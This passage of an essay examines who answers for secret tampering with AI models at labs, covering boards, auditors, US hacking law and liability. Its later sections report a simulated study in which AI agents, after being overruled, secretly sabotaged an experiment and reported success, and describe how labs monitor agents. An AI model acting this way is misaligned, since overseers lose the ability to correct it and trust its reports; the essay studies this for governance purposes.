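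The chief executive has to answer first to the company's board, which can normally dismiss him. Directors hear mostly from executives, so they need a second source of information. Internal auditors, employees who check whether the company follows its own rules, can provide it, but only if a committee of the board hires them, sets their budget and alone can dismiss them. They could check whether every request for unusual access that senior staff made over six months has a reason and a second signature. They wouldn't need to understand the model to do this.

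A founder who controls most of the votes can replace directors who ask too many questions. At such a company only outsiders can hold the founder to account, and other industries show how easily outside oversight fails. Thompson wants overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that the two conflict, because the people who know an industry best usually come from it.

Before the BP oil spill of 2010, a single US agency both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, and it let many safety violations pass. The government later split the agency into three. A lab repeats the mistake if the person responsible for the launch date also decides whether the safety review is complete.

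Auditors could be compromised as credit rating agencies were before the financial crisis, when the agencies gave their highest rating to some very risky securities under heavy pressure from investment banks. Rating such products brought Moody's nearly half its revenue in the year before the collapse, and some agency analysts knew the securities were almost worthless. The audit rules in Illinois remove only part of this pressure, because an auditor chosen by the developer will want the contract again next year. A state could weaken that incentive by assigning auditors itself or by limiting how many years one firm may audit the same lab.

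Adding overseers also adds to the number of people who share responsibility. Thompson warns that if one body oversees another, somebody will ask who oversees the first, and the question can be repeated without end. He prefers bodies with different jobs that work side by side. One of his examples is a citizens' advisory council, like the one set up after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, whose members would give more weight to public harm than industry experts do. AI labs could try a similar council of customers. It could demand to know why a lab had closed an investigation, though it couldn't detect a secret change itself.

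### What the law can reach

Under a contract, an employer can sue an employee who tampers with a system, as ByteDance did, but the employer decides whether to sue. A lawsuit is unlikely if an executive ordered the change.

Criminal law doesn't depend on the employer in the same way, but how it applies is uncertain. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably bring other cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested that law against authorised employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

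The doubt arises because much of the act concerns people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his access, even though his reason was improper, because he was entitled to use the database. A researcher who edits training data with her own login seems to be in a similar position. The engineer in the bookkeeping case would be easier to prosecute, because she used an account that nobody had given her.

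Another part of the act punishes people who intentionally damage a computer system without authorisation, and it defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data or a program. Insiders have been convicted under it, including Michael Thomas, an IT manager who deleted his employer's backups before he left. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017, even though deleting files was part of his job. It is debatable whether halving a penalty in a training run counts as damage, because the model still works, though not in the way colleagues believe. An executive could also argue that he was the person who gave authorisation.

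Banerjee and Aarne consider attacks by insiders only moderately likely, partly because the legal consequences are severe. That is less reassuring if the law may not cover the most obvious kind of insider.

The bookkeeping firms would have to rely on civil law. American employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and the engineer was trying to improve the product, so the lab could not easily avoid liability for what she did. Its terms of use, which probably warn that answers may be wrong, would be a better defense. Nissenbaum criticized this kind of disclaimer in 1996. It seems reasonable for the ordinary mistakes of a model that the lab tested honestly, but much less so when the lab sold a model whose penalty was different from what its own testers believed.

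The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cautions against treating responsibility and legal liability as the same thing. A reviewer who approved the request without reading it is unlikely to be sued, but he still owes the testers an explanation, because they spent weeks defending a result that his approval had made false.

### When an AI agent makes the change

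In the invented case, an AI agent instead of the engineer might halve the penalty, label the edit routine and report that all was well. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, explain that "leading" means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August.

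An AI agent has concealed a change to an experiment, though only in a simulation. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a report on Anthropic's research blog, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models 20 times each in a simulated AI lab. The model was working on an experiment it had objected to on ethical grounds. In the transcript they describe in detail, the fictional project lead had overruled the model and restricted where it could post messages. The model then altered the experiment so that it would do nothing, and reported a successful run.

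| Outcome in the simulated lab | Runs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly | 11 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered and told the team | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly | 1 of 20 |
| The other ten models interfered secretly | 0 of 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 interfered and told the team | 13 of 20 |

These counts don't show how often models do this in real work. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour and refined this one mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. Developers have since released newer models. But the results do separate secrecy from unilateral action. Most models that overrode the team did so openly, so people could reverse the decision. A just culture would treat those runs very differently from the secret ones.

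When an agent interferes without being asked, blaming the model would achieve little, whether or not it acted with intention, because it has no salary to lose and can't compensate anyone. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which causes a death but intends nothing, and Cooper and colleagues apply this to machine learning systems as well. The comparison fits less well now. In the simulation, Gemini reasoned that open resistance would fail, chose a subtler course, and later admitted that it had hidden its actions.

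A lab can treat a model that makes a secret change as it would treat an employee under investigation. Apollo Research notes that most US government rules on insiders refer to "a person" and so may not cover AI models. It recommends that labs decide in advance which behaviours disqualify a model from access, then contain any model that shows them, revoke its permissions and hold a formal review. An investigation of an engineer covers her own work, but a review of a model has to cover the work of every agent running it, because they may all share the inclination to tamper.

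The people around the agent still have to answer for what they did. In the bookkeeping case, the manager ignored the warning and the reviewer didn't read the request, no matter who made the edit. Whoever gave the agent its task and permissions should answer for both, and for anything she signed on its behalf. Whoever decided to release the agent for such work after its developers had tested it should answer too. If the agent came from another company, that company should answer for any tendency it knew about and didn't disclose.

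The lab should answer to outsiders for its agents as fully as for its staff. It can't use surprise as an excuse, because Thompson's standard requires only that it should have known such mistakes were probable, and by late 2026 the labs themselves had published evidence that they were.

But it would be unfair to make the supervising engineer answer for everything. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that the company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Those 50 are probably less than one in a million of all the records. An engineer in charge of fifty agents can't read everything they do, and naming her as responsible would mostly give the lab someone to blame. As agents take over more of the work, more of the responsibility belongs to the executives who decided how much to delegate and how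 little to check.

Pistillo and colleagues propose ways to test whether people properly check what they approve. A lab would list the decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. It would then slip deliberately flawed proposals from agents into the queue and count how many the responsible people reject. American airports already test security staff this way, by projecting fictitious weapons onto their X-ray screens. The AI labs have tested their automated monitors similarly, but as of November 2026 nobody had published such a test of the human reviewers behind them. An executive who rejects only two of twenty flawed proposals is approving the rest on trust, and the board should know that before an agent's change reaches customers.

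An easier precaution comes from the simulated lab. Before the release, the fictional project lead asked Gemini whether it had left any local changes out of its summary, and it disclosed what it had done. That is only one transcript, and a more determined model might lie. Still, a lab could ask every agent and engineer who worked on a release the same question. The engineer who wrote "routine clean-up" would then have had to confess or lie directly to the testers, and either would have made it easier to decide what she should answer for.
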